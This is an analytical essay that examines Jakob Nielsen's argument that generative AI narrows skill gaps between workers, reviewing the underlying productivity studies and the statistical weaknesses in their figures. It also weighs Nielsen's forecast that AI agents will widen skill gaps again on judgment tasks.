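# Jakob Nielsen's argument that AI narrows skill gaps between workers

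## Nielsen's claim and how he explains it

Jakob Nielsen, a usability researcher, has argued since May 2023 that generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request) narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers at a task by helping the weaker ones more. He has worked in usability, the study of how easily people get things done with a product, for more than four decades. The biography on his own site, UX Tigers' *Jakob Nielsen*, lists his jobs at Bell Communications Research and Sun Microsystems and his ten rules of thumb for designing interfaces. In 1998 he and Donald Norman founded the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, according to Aarhus University's *Jakob Nielsen receives ACM SigCHI lifetime practice award*. His profession, the research and design work that makes products usable, is now usually called user experience, or UX.

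Economists ran several of the studies Nielsen relies on. They measured how long people take to do a task with a given tool and how good the result is, which usability researchers also want to know. In spring 2023, Nielsen complained in *ChatGPT Lifts Business Professionals' Productivity and Improves Work Quality* that UX studies rarely assess the quality of the work people produce, although that work is the point of most computer use.

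Nielsen was also interested in differences between users long before ChatGPT. His May 2006 Alertbox column, *Variability in User Performance*, compared a user slower than three quarters of the group with one faster than three quarters on the same task. The slower user took 1.8 times as long at text editing, 2.4 times as long on websites and 3.0 times as long at programming. Nielsen concluded that people differ more as tasks get harder, and he gave short-term memory as one reason. Someone who can hold six pieces of information in mind has a great advantage on a website over someone who can hold four, but little advantage in a decent word processor.

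The *skill gap* is the difference in measured output or quality between stronger and weaker workers doing the same task, where "stronger" and "weaker" refer to how well they did the task without AI. *Throughput* is the number of tasks completed in a given time, so a writer who cuts the time for a memo from 30 minutes to 20 saves a third of the time and raises throughput by half. A *production task* results in a piece of work, such as a memo, a program or a reply to a customer. A *judgment task* involves deciding what should be done, choosing among results, or supervising an AI's work.

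In a *randomized experiment*, researchers assign the AI tool at random, so the groups differ only by chance and in whether they have the tool. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to a random half of 444 professionals. In a *staggered rollout*, an employer gives the tool to groups of workers on different dates, and researchers compare those who have it with those still waiting.

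### The claim of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, Nielsen published *AI Vastly Improves Productivity for Business Users and Reduces Skill Gaps*, which compared three studies of workers using AI. Throughput rose by 14% among customer support agents, 59% among professionals writing short business documents and 126% among programmers. In each study, he found that the weaker or less experienced workers had gained most. He wrote that people would always differ in ability, but that the size of the difference in real work was not fixed. Earlier that spring, when he had only the writing study, he had said only that ChatGPT seemed to reduce skill inequalities. He became more confident because three separate teams, studying different jobs with different methods, had reached much the same result.

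Nielsen summed up the claim by calling AI tools forklifts for the mind, a comparison he has used ever since and that echoes Steve Jobs's description of computers as bicycles for the mind. A forklift driver still has to decide how to stack the pallets but no longer needs the muscles to move them, so strong workers lose most of their advantage over weak ones. In *Does AI Numb the Brain?*, Nielsen (2024) conceded that warehouse workers who sit in a driver's seat all day lose their muscles. He did not expect the same of knowledge workers, because he thought AI would leave them with harder thinking to do. The forklift narrows the gap in what workers get done, but the gap in what they could lift unaided either stays the same or changes in ways that a count of pallets would not show.

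Nielsen at first saw a paradox in the three studies. Within each job, the weakest workers gained most, which suggests that AI makes up for a lack of ability. But across the three jobs, the gains were larger where the work was more mentally demanding, rising from support to writing to programming, as if AI helped most where the work required the most ability.

Nielsen's tentative explanation was limited working memory, which he had also pointed to in 2006. He suggested that AI takes over much of the work of handling large amounts of information. This helps more in demanding tasks, which strain everyone, and for people who can keep fewer things in mind at once, because almost any task strains them. He added that weaker workers normally spend so much effort handling information that they have little left for creativity, and that AI frees them to be creative.

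Nielsen had little evidence for this answer. None of the results he cited included a measure of memory. He ranked the jobs by difficulty himself, and the studies differed in many other ways. For example, the support figure covers months of ordinary work, while the programming figure covers a single assignment. A month later, in *AI Makes Happy Geeks*, Nielsen (2023) still described the link between demanding jobs and larger gains as a theory awaiting validation.

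The throughput figures Nielsen reported next did not support the idea that AI helps more with demanding work. Throughput rose 33% for management consultants, on the one task where the researchers recorded time, and 23% for law students, both well below the 59% for routine business documents. Writing on UX Tigers, Nielsen attributed the consultants' smaller gain to their already being excellent performers. That may be right, but it takes a pattern seen within jobs, where stronger workers gain less, and uses it to explain a difference between jobs. It also provides no evidence that demanding work benefits more.

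### From repetition to forecast

The claim that AI narrows skill gaps held up better, and Nielsen repeated it as new studies came out. In September 2023, on UX Tigers, he extended it to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, describing "a narrowing (though not an elimination)" of the gap. In February 2024, in *UX Roundup*, he did the same for 59 law students at the University of Minnesota, many of whom had moved from mediocre grades to good ones with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4. That August, in *AI Increases Creativity in Writing Fiction and Narrows the Creativity Gap* (2024), he reported that among some 300 people writing eight-sentence stories, AI story ideas had helped the least creative writers most. He again noted that performance had become more similar but not identical.

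Nielsen gave the fullest version of his argument in *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity*, published on July 22, 2026. He wrote that by 2024 he had come to regard the narrowing as settled science "for current AI on production tasks". But in the same article he forecast a reversal, which he labelled speculation. As AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own toward a goal set by a person) take over production, he expects people to be left with judgment tasks, at which the talented will pull ahead again. He compared the narrowing to the forklift, which nearly anyone can learn to drive in two days, and the reversal to the tower crane, whose operator is scarce and well paid because mistakes cost so much.

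### Five mechanisms

In 2026, Nielsen listed five mechanisms by which AI narrows skill gaps between workers, none of which involves working memory. The main one is that AI performs at roughly the same level no matter who uses it. A weak worker who accepts the AI's draft rises to that level, while a strong worker has much less to gain.

Some evidence supports the idea that AI performs at a common level for all users. In the consulting experiment, as UX Tigers reported, consultants averaged 4.1 out of 10 without AI, 5.6 with GPT-4, and 5.8 with GPT-4 and a little training in how to instruct it, so the training added much less than the tool did. But in *The Articulation Barrier*, published six days before the forklift article, Nielsen warned that AI tools demand a skill in writing prose that half the population finds difficult. If that skill affects what the AI returns, the AI's level varies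 with the user, probably in favour of people who already write well. Even if the level is the same for all users, it can change over time. Nielsen's "First Law of AI" holds that today's AI is the worst we will ever have.

AI can also pass on the know-how of top performers. The AI assistant in the customer support study had learned from transcripts of the firm's best agents, so novices received the best agents' advice while those agents, as Nielsen put it in 2026, only heard their own advice repeated back to them. Taken strictly, this explanation fits a tool built from one firm's records better than it fits a general chatbot. In 2023, Nielsen had suggested a different reason why the same top agents gained little: they were the most likely to dismiss the AI's recommendations, even when these were right. That would mean they missed an available gain, which training might have recovered, whereas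 his later explanation implies that they had nothing to gain.

Nielsen's explanation also relies on the fact that people can often recognize good work that they cannot produce. One of his ten rules for interfaces, "recognition rather than recall", rests on a similar observation about memory. He argued that when AI supplies the options, a junior designer who can only tell the good one from the bad ones can now deliver the good one. He had made a similar argument about older professionals in *Generative AI Enhances Old Users' Intellectual Performance Through Wise Winnowing* (June 2023). Because they come up with fewer new ideas than they once did, he proposed that they let AI generate many and then pick the best. But their ability to pick came from decades of experience, which junior designers lack.

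This mechanism narrows the gap only if people differ less in recognizing quality than in producing it. In one passage of Nielsen's 2026 article, a junior designer can pick out the good option, but in the article's forecast, the junior designer faces ten attractive, subtly wrong mockups and can't tell which to keep. The two passages are compatible if obvious faults are easy for anyone to see and subtle ones are not, but then AI's effect on the gap depends on which kind of fault its output tends to have.

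Nielsen also held that the AI models of the time helped more with mechanics than with judgment. They supplied the grammar, structure, boilerplate and standard frameworks that weak performers lack, but less of the taste and originality that give top performers their lead. This argument would weaken as models improved at taste and originality.

His last item, the ceiling on grading scales, differs from the others because it affects only how the gap is measured. It hides part of the stronger worker's improvement, so the measured gap shrinks more than the real one. On a scale from 0 to 10, an expert who scores 8.5 can improve by at most 1.5 points, while someone at 4 has room for 6. Nielsen had noticed this in law students' grades in 2024, where a student already at the maximum of 4.0 could not score higher even if the work improved. He therefore advised treating the exact percentages with mild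 suspicion but maintained that the narrowing was real. The support study offers some evidence for his view, since it counted inquiries handled per hour, a measure with no fixed maximum.

### Bob and Alice

Nielsen used two imaginary writers to illustrate the common level of AI. Bob writes at the 30th percentile of the profession, meaning better than 30% of its members, and Alice at the 95th. The AI drafts at perhaps the 80th, Nielsen's rough estimate for everyday professional tasks. The table shows his case, then a hypothetical one in which a better model drafts at the 97th percentile.

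| Situation | Bob | Alice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | 30 | 95 | 65 |
| AI drafts at 80; both submit the draft | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| AI drafts at 80; Alice edits back to her own level | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| AI drafts at 97; both submit the draft | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| AI drafts at 97; Alice edits back to her own level | 97 | 95 | Bob leads by 2 |

If both submit the 80th-percentile draft, the 65-point gap disappears, but only 50 of those points come from Bob's improvement, and the other 15 come from Alice's work getting worse. Nielsen expects Alice to avoid that loss by editing heavily, in which case AI saves her time but does little to improve her work, and a 15-point gap remains.

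Percentiles somewhat overstate how much the gap narrows. A percentile measures how many people a writer outperforms, not by how much, and people near the top of a profession tend to be spread further apart in quality than people in the middle. Alice's lead drops from 65 percentile points to 15, or 23% of the original gap. But if quality follows a bell curve, the distance from the 80th percentile to the 95th is about 37% of the distance from the 30th to the 95th, so she keeps more of her lead than the percentile points suggest.

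If each writer submits the better of the AI's draft and their own work, an AI that drafts below Bob's level doesn't change the gap. Between Bob's level and Alice's, each point of improvement in the AI narrows the gap by a point. Once the AI drafts better than Alice, the gap is zero and stays there. The reasoning that explains the narrowing therefore implies that better drafts will close the gap on production tasks, and it gives no reason to expect that better drafts alone would reverse the narrowing.

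Alice might even fall behind if she keeps correcting drafts that are better than her corrections. Nielsen gave a precedent from chess, where teams of a human and a computer beat computers alone for roughly a decade after 1998, but where the human partner now weakens the team. He also cited an experiment on law-school exams in which GPT-4, with good prompting, outscored the average student who had its help. Part of that gap may have come from the students' prompts rather than their edits, but either way their involvement made the results worse than GPT-4 could achieve.

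For the gap to widen as Nielsen forecast, Alice's advantage must therefore move to deciding which memo to write or which of ten drafts to send, and AI must not match her at those decisions. The example leaves out this premise. Nielsen allowed that AI might eventually match her, but guessed that human judgment will keep its premium until at least 2030 in organizations where the goals are political and a named person has to answer for the outcome.

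## The 2023 studies of support agents, writers and programmers

Nielsen first made his claim based on three papers that appeared between February and April 2023. The papers on support agents and writers show the gap narrowing, but in speed of work for the agents and in quality for the writers. The paper on programmers gives his claim little support, and Nielsen reported one of its results backwards.

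### Support agents and the 35% figure

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a Fortune 500 software company. Most worked in the Philippines and helped owners of small American businesses, in chats averaging 40 minutes. Of these agents, 1,636 received an AI assistant, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents during the chat. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could ignore.

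The assistant used one of OpenAI's GPT language models, with further training on customer chats. Its developer labelled each chat by whether the agent had solved the problem, how long that took, and whether the company rated the agent a top performer. The suggestions therefore drew on the habits of the best agents, who tend, for example, to ask more questions before diagnosing the problem.

Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, rather than assigning it at random. Agents who eventually received it were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 among those who never did, so simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the tool's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents without it, and they adjusted for time on the job. They estimated a gain of 0.30 problems an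 hour, or 13.8%, the figure Nielsen used. In the version they published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, the gain is 15%. The percentage is higher because in their 2024 revision they divided the same estimate of 0.30 by a lower starting rate, 1.97 instead of 2.12.

"Generative AI at Work" measured support agents' skill by ranking them on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction in the months before they got the AI assistant. It averaged the rankings and split the agents into fifths. With the assistant, the bottom fifth solved 35% more problems an hour (36% in the 2024 revision), while the top fifth showed no gain.

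A 35% gain for weak agents closes only part of the gap. Suppose a weak agent solves 1.5 problems an hour and a strong one solves 3.5. With the assistant, the weak agent solves about 2.0 and the strong one still solves 3.5, so the gap shrinks by about a quarter, from 2.0 problems an hour to about 1.5. The weak agent would have to improve by 133% to catch up.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already reported in their April 2023 draft that, with the assistant, the best agents solved a slightly smaller share of their problems and satisfied customers slightly less. Both declines were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Nielsen gave only the average for all agents, a rise of 1.3 percentage points in the share of problems solved, and concluded that the assistant had probably improved quality a little. In the 2024 revision, that average rise was no longer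 significant. Some of the narrowing in quality came from the top agents getting worse, as happens to Alice when she submits the AI's draft unedited. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), on a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also describes disruption to the work of top-performing agents.

In 2023, Nielsen argued that the top agents didn't gain because experienced agents dismissed good advice. At first, agents with more than a year on the job did follow fewer of the suggestions than those with less than three months (30% against 37%), but the difference disappeared after five months. The difference between strong and weak agents was even smaller. The best agents came to follow more of the suggestions even though, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, doing so slightly lowered the quality of their chats. This fits Nielsen's earlier explanation less well than his later one, that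 top agents had little to gain from their own advice.

The wording of the chats also suggests that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, chats by strong and weak agents scored 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it, and the weak agents changed their language more.

New agents also improved faster with the assistant. They went from solving about 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5 in two months, instead of the eight to ten months it took without it, and by the fifth month they were solving more than 3. Agents who received the assistant in their fifth month had improved at the slower pace until then and sped up afterwards, so the faster progress probably wasn't due to better recruits. Nielsen described this as learning four times as fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided the term "learning curve" because they could not tell whether the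 agents were learning or only following recommendations. Distinguishing the two requires observing how the agents perform when the assistant is unavailable.

### Writers' grades and regression to the mean

Noy and Zhang had the best measure of skill in the three studies, because everyone in their experiment first wrote a document without AI. The participants were marketers, consultants, managers and other professionals, who wrote press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Before writing a second document, half of them signed up for ChatGPT. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to complete a similar task. Three people from the writer's occupation, who did not know which writers had ChatGPT, graded each document from 1 to 7.

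On the second document, the control group averaged 27 minutes and a grade of 3.8, while the ChatGPT group averaged 17 minutes and a grade of 4.5. Nielsen took these figures from the March 2023 draft. The version Noy and Zhang published in *Science* that July covers 453 people instead of 444 and has nearly the same averages.

As evidence that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between writers, Nielsen cited two figures relating their grades on the first task to their grades on the second, 0.49 without ChatGPT and 0.25 with it. He called them correlations, as Noy and Zhang do in their text, but in their graph the same numbers are slopes. As slopes, they mean that writers who scored one point higher than others on the first task scored about half a point higher on the second without ChatGPT, and only a quarter of a point higher with it.

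The flatter slope is better evidence than a lower correlation that the stronger writers' lead shrank. More random noise in the second grades would lower the correlation even if weaker writers gained no more than stronger ones. That noise would make the slope harder to estimate but would not systematically flatten it.

About half of that lead disappeared even without AI, through *regression to the mean*. People with extreme results tend to land closer to the average the next time, because the extreme result was usually partly luck. A writer may get a 2 partly because of an awkward topic or harsh graders, and will probably do better on the next document with or without ChatGPT. If Noy and Zhang had followed only the ChatGPT users, they would have seen three quarters of the lead disappear and might have credited all of it to the tool. Luck affected the control group's scores in the same way,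 so ChatGPT's own effect is the drop from 0.49 to 0.25, which halves the remaining lead. In the later manuscript, Noy and Zhang compared grades given by the same evaluator and found a larger drop, from 0.41 to about 0.14.

The slopes and average grades in the March draft imply roughly the following second-task grades for a weak and a strong writer.

| Grade on first task | Second task without ChatGPT | Second task with ChatGPT |
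|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Gap | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Nielsen wrote that the difference between good and bad writers shrank from between two and three points to roughly one, and said he had judged this by eye from the graphs. He got the proportion about right, but even a two-point gap on the second task requires writers who were four points apart on the first, on a scale that spans only six. For two writers one point apart on the first task, AI shrinks the gap on the second from half a point to a quarter.

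The slopes show that the gap narrowed between writers who had done well unaided and those who had done badly. Testing whether grades as a whole became more alike would require comparing the spread of second-task grades in the two groups. The slopes' standard errors allow a rough check, because they grow as individual grades scatter more widely around the line. The standard error was 0.053 in the control group and 0.065 in the ChatGPT group. Since the groups were similar in size and in first-task grades, second-task grades probably scattered about a fifth more widely around the line with ChatGPT. That would roughly cancel the effect of the flatter slope and leave the overall spread about as wide as in the control group. Some of the scatter may come from the fifth of the ChatGPT group who chose not to use it. The skill gap narrowed in that prior ability mattered less, but the experiment offers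 weaker support for the idea that everyone's work converges on one level.

Regression to the mean could also have distorted the support study, since an agent who ranked in the bottom fifth after a bad few months would tend to recover even without the assistant. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the top, middle and bottom thirds of agents before and after they received the assistant. Regression to the mean should have pulled the top third down, but all three groups kept improving. The check is weaker for the bottom third, because a recovery from bad luck would also look like improvement.

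ChatGPT narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers in quality but not in speed. According to Noy and Zhang, both groups saved about ten minutes, but only the weak writers got better grades. The 59% rise in throughput that Nielsen reported therefore contributed little to the narrowing.

Nielsen also misjudged why the grades rose. He thought ChatGPT had freed people to edit more thoroughly, which he took as a sign of human-computer symbiosis, but Noy and Zhang had found the opposite in the draft he used. People were active for only about three minutes after pasting in the AI's text, those who spent longer did not get better grades, and the finished documents scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. In the draft, 68% of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted the first output unedited. In the later manuscript the share is 33%, but most of the editing described there was superficial,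 such as filling in a placeholder. Weak writers improved because ChatGPT wrote better than they did, which is the main mechanism Nielsen proposed three years later.

### Programmers and years of experience

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers in spring 2022 and randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer works. Everyone had to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, and was timed until the code passed twelve automatic tests. The 35 people in each group who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it.

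Someone who needs 55.8% less time can complete 126% more such tasks in a week, which is how Nielsen arrived at his figure. But the estimate is very imprecise because the study had so few people. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89% less time, or from 27% to about 800% more tasks in a week.

Nielsen conceded that an assignment of under three hours was no great challenge for professionals but wrote that it was "not a toy problem". The instructions asked participants to write a "toy HTTP server engine", which did not have to handle real network requests.

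Peng and colleagues did not have the programmers complete a first task without AI, so they had no direct measure of skill. They used years of professional experience instead and found that less experienced programmers gained more, with a p-value of 0.06. If experience made no difference, chance would still produce a pattern at least this strong about 6% of the time.

To support this marginal result, Nielsen wrote that programmers who spent fewer hours a day coding had also gained more (p = 0.02), and he assumed that people with more daily practice are better programmers on average. But Peng and colleagues had found that programmers who coded more hours a day gained more. Under Nielsen's assumption, that finding conflicts with the marginal result and, on stronger evidence, suggests that Copilot helped better programmers more.

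Neither result is solid. The researchers tested eight characteristics on only 70 people, so at least one was more likely to look significant by chance, and long hours may reflect a heavy workload rather than skill. They also graded the code only by the twelve tests, as Nielsen pointed out, so a novice who quickly wrote insecure or hard-to-maintain code that passed them would have counted as a success.

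Later research on programmers is more favorable to Nielsen's claim, though mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites three field experiments at large firms, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks most among less experienced developers. *Generative AI and labour productivity* reports that the gains at the Chinese company Ant Group were clear mainly among junior staff. Senior programmers there gained less because they used the tool less, not because it was less useful to them, so the narrowing might fade if they used it more. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites experiments in which AI did not help junior developers and sometimes hindered them.

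### Agreement among the studies and the 66% average

Without the programmers, Nielsen had two studies in agreement instead of three, but the two partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed thousands of people through months of ordinary work, but at one company and without random assignment for most of them. Noy and Zhang used random assignment, but each person wrote only two short documents, and two thirds of the participants had never used ChatGPT. Both studies found larger gains for weaker workers, which is good evidence that AI could narrow skill gaps in 2023.

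Both settings also made that result more likely. The support agents worked with a fairly stable product, and their assistant had learned from the best agents. The writing tasks fitted into short, self-contained prompts and required no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang listed these features of the writing tasks as limitations and expected human skills to matter more in real jobs.

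Nielsen's best-known number from the three studies is a 66% average rise in throughput. It is the plain mean of 13.8, 59 and 126, so 70 programmers count for as much as 5,179 support agents. Weighted by sample size, the average would be about 19%, but that mostly reflects one support operation, so it isn't the right figure for office work in general either. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined the results of many more studies and estimated an average gain of 17%. They also found some evidence that experiments yield larger gains than studies without random assignment, as happened in Nielsen's three.

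Nielsen equated the 66% gain with 47 years of American productivity growth at 1.4% a year. He divided 66 by 1.4, but growth compounds, so output per hour would rise by 66% in about 36 years at that rate. He cautioned that the gain applies only to tasks that AI can support, and that it came from early tools and mostly from first-time users. He had no data on how these factors balanced, so he assumed that they cancelled out.

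The average does not measure the skill gap, since a tool could raise everyone's throughput by 66% without changing their ranking or relative differences. The average also depends heavily on the programming experiment, which has the weakest evidence of narrowing. Without that experiment, the mean of the other two figures is 36%.

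## Later experiments on producing, choosing and supervising work

Experiments since the 2023 papers mostly confirm that AI narrows the skill gap on production tasks, although at Alibaba the gap narrowed partly because the best workers got worse. There is less evidence on judgment tasks. In Kenya, AI advice widened the gap between stronger and weaker business owners. None of the studies behind Nielsen's forecast compares the gap between strong and weak supervisors of AI agents with the gap between the same people working without agents.

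### Customer service at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* covers 5,940 support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, all with less than a year in the job. In January 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of them, chosen at random, for four weeks. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

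Access to the assistant had little effect on average. Chats became 1.1% shorter, ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. But the effects differed greatly between workers. The researchers split them into fifths by their customer ratings over the previous four weeks.

| Workers, by earlier ratings | Change in time per chat | Change in customer rating |
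|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | −5.9% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | no clear change | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −2.3% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | no clear change | no clear change |
| Top fifth | no clear change | −0.28 |

The top fifth's customers also came back slightly more often, by 0.9 percentage points.

The researchers think the assistant disrupted the top workers' routine. Taobao's workers typically handle two or three chats at once. When top workers used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, mainly later in a chat, after the assistant had made its suggestions. More of their customers returned within ten minutes. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they did not control how workers divided their attention.

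Nielsen attributed the decline to top workers multitasking more and to the suggestions falling below their standards. The data support the first reason better than the second. Top workers used suggestions in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, and the AI's diagnoses were about as reliable in their chats as in anyone else's. Top workers were also at least as selective as other workers about which suggestions they used.

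If the ratings are taken at face value, the gap between the top and bottom fifths of workers narrowed by 1.1 points, and about a quarter of that came from the decline at the top. A smaller skill gap is not an improvement in itself, because here customers who reached the best workers got worse service. If Alibaba had given the assistant only to the other four fifths, the gap would have narrowed less but average service would have been better.

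The changes in ratings are also suspiciously large. The researchers estimate that using the assistant in every chat, instead of none, would raise the bottom fifth's ratings by 2.1 points and lower the top fifth's by 1.5, on a scale from 1 to 5. Regression to the mean would also raise the bottom group's ratings and lower the top group's.

Random assignment solves this problem only if the analysis compares workers with and without the assistant within the same fifth. The researchers describe their comparison for the top fifth that way. But their main equation adjusts for fixed differences between workers, changes that affect everyone on a given day, and conditions on the previous day, such as how many chats a worker handled at once. None of these adjustments removes a recovery from bad luck, so if the researchers used the same ones for the separate fifths, some of the bottom fifth's recovery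 would count as an effect of AI. The changes in speed and repeat contacts are less vulnerable because the researchers did not rank workers on those measures. They also report similar results when they rank workers by other measures, such as speed.

In the older 2023 study of Boston Consulting Group consultants, the skill gap narrowed without losses at the top. According to Nielsen, on tasks that suited the AI, quality rose by 43% for the lower half of consultants and 17% for the upper half.

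### General and specialist tasks at a central bank

Marsal and Perkowski (2025), in *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, tested whether the kind of task matters. According to Nielsen, 101 employees of the National Bank of Slovakia took part in June 2024. Each completed 14 general tasks of about four minutes, such as proofreading a paragraph or explaining how to unjam a printer, and two half-hour tasks from their own specialty. Economists, for example, forecast GDP, and payments staff responded to a simulated security breach. The tasks came in pairs, and each employee did one task in each pair with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other without AI.

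On the general tasks, weaker employees gained most in quality and stronger employees gained most in speed, though the speed result was noisier. AI therefore narrowed the gap in quality but widened the gap in speed. Employers could reach opposite conclusions about the same staff depending on whether they count finished tasks or grade them. Results on speed were already mixed in the 2023 studies, where the gap narrowed among support agents but not among writers.

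On the specialist tasks, the average grade rose from 2.2 to 4.9 out of 10, but neither weaker nor stronger employees clearly gained more. If both gained equally, AI did not change the gap between them. But the experiment had only 101 people, with two specialist tasks each, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Later in the same article, Nielsen wrote that skilled employees who knew both their field and the tool gained the most on the hardest tasks. This claim goes beyond the measured result, in which the skill pattern disappeared, and relies on what participants told the researchers afterwards.

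The experiment also gives a reason to expect AI to narrow skill gaps less in ordinary work. Employees from routine jobs gained the most when everyone did the same range of tasks. But AI improved performance by 58% on non-routine tasks and only 24% on routine ones, and people in routine jobs seldom do non-routine tasks. The extra benefit they got from AI may therefore be smaller in their usual work.

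### Nielsen's forecast of a reversal

In all of these experiments, people got help with producing something. In July 2026, Nielsen forecast that AI agents would widen skill gaps again, but that forecast is about judgment tasks. He compares directing agents to operating a tower crane, which takes a scarce skill, and using a chatbot to driving a forklift.

He also compared giving everyone AI agents to promoting everyone to manager. He argued that directing 50 agents multiplies the effect of every decision by 50, and that larger teams have never made managers' results more equal.

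If agents multiply the value of two workers' decisions by the same factor, the gap between them grows in dollars but not as a ratio. Suppose one worker's decisions are worth $6 an hour and another's are worth $10. If agents multiply both by 50, the gap grows from $4 to $200, but the stronger worker still produces 1.67 times as much as the weaker one. The ratio grows only if the stronger worker gets more out of each agent, or if the weaker worker makes some harmful decisions, which agents would also multiply.

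### Choosing among AI suggestions

The best evidence that weak choices can do harm comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food shops and internet cafés. They gave a randomly chosen half access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. The researchers then surveyed the owners four times about their revenue and profit.

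The adviser had no detectable effect on average. Revenue and profit rose by about 15% among owners whose businesses had done better than the median beforehand, and fell by about 8% among the rest. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports a gain of over 15% and a loss of nearly 10%, but the researchers say only that stronger owners "may have benefited". Their caution fits the 2024 figures, in which the loss (p = 0.007) and the difference between the two groups (p = 0.013) were statistically significant but the gain (p = 0.07) was not.

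Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Users received about 24 suggestions on average, and weaker owners tended to pick generic ones. About 51% of weaker owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, compared with 39% of those without it. Cutting prices loses money unless sales rise enough to compensate. Stronger owners more often found something specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or gaming accessories to rent out in an internet café.

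AI did widen a gap here, and Nielsen's explanation, that weaker owners made worse choices, is plausible. But Otis and colleagues ranked owners by revenue and profit, not by judgment, and owners of stronger businesses may also have had more money to carry out a good idea. The researchers had planned the comparison of stronger and weaker owners in advance, but their analysis of what owners chose was exploratory.

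The result also depends on how the adviser worked. The researchers instructed it to offer three to five suggestions per question, and its only information about a business was what the owner typed. An AI with access to the accounts could have ranked the suggestions or warned against a discount. The owners' judgment would then have mattered less, because the AI would have done some of the choosing.

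Choosing well also means knowing when to trust the AI over your own judgment. In a 2024 paper that Nielsen cites, Caplin, Deming and colleagues measured people's ability at a task and how accurately they judged that ability. Overconfident people ignored correct advice from the AI, while underconfident people followed wrong advice. Among people of equal ability, those who judged themselves accurately gained far more. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 percentage points. Nielsen reports that a 2026 study of radiologists reading chest X-rays found the same pattern.

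Nielsen counts this as evidence for his forecast, but people with low ability still gained most on average, even though they had to decide when to follow the AI. The experiment shows a new gap between people who know their limits and people who don't. That would widen the old gap between strong and weak workers only if weak workers were also much worse at judging their own ability. Even then, telling people how good they are might be easier than improving their ability.

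### Supervising AI agents

Evidence on directing agents comes mainly from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's tool for directing an AI agent that writes and runs software. The sessions took place between October 2025 and April 2026, so they used much newer models than the experiments above. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

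Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. The ratings measured expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow would count as an expert.

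Experts got more done with the agent. It took 12 actions in response to a typical expert prompt, compared with 5 for a novice's. Sessions counted as verified successes if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

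These figures fit Nielsen's forecast, but they cannot show that expertise caused the success. Experts may choose different tasks or prepare them better. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, estimated value, subject and month, which removes only some of those differences. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts. If a session went badly for reasons unrelated to the user's expertise and Claude had to correct the user repeatedly, the user could be rated a novice because of the failure.

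Even if expertise did cause the success, the analysis would not show that agents widen the gap, because it does not include people working without one. A novice who succeeds in 15% of sessions with an agent might never have succeeded alone, in which case the agent may have narrowed the gap. The results by occupation also suggest narrowing. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%, though many people in other jobs would probably have struggled to write the code themselves.

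Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only modestly better than intermediates. This also fits poorly with the crane comparison, which implies that directing an agent well takes rare mastery like a crane operator's. If the pattern holds, a worker needs only a working knowledge of the subject to direct an agent well. Beginners would then fall behind, while the best workers would have only a small lead over competent ones.

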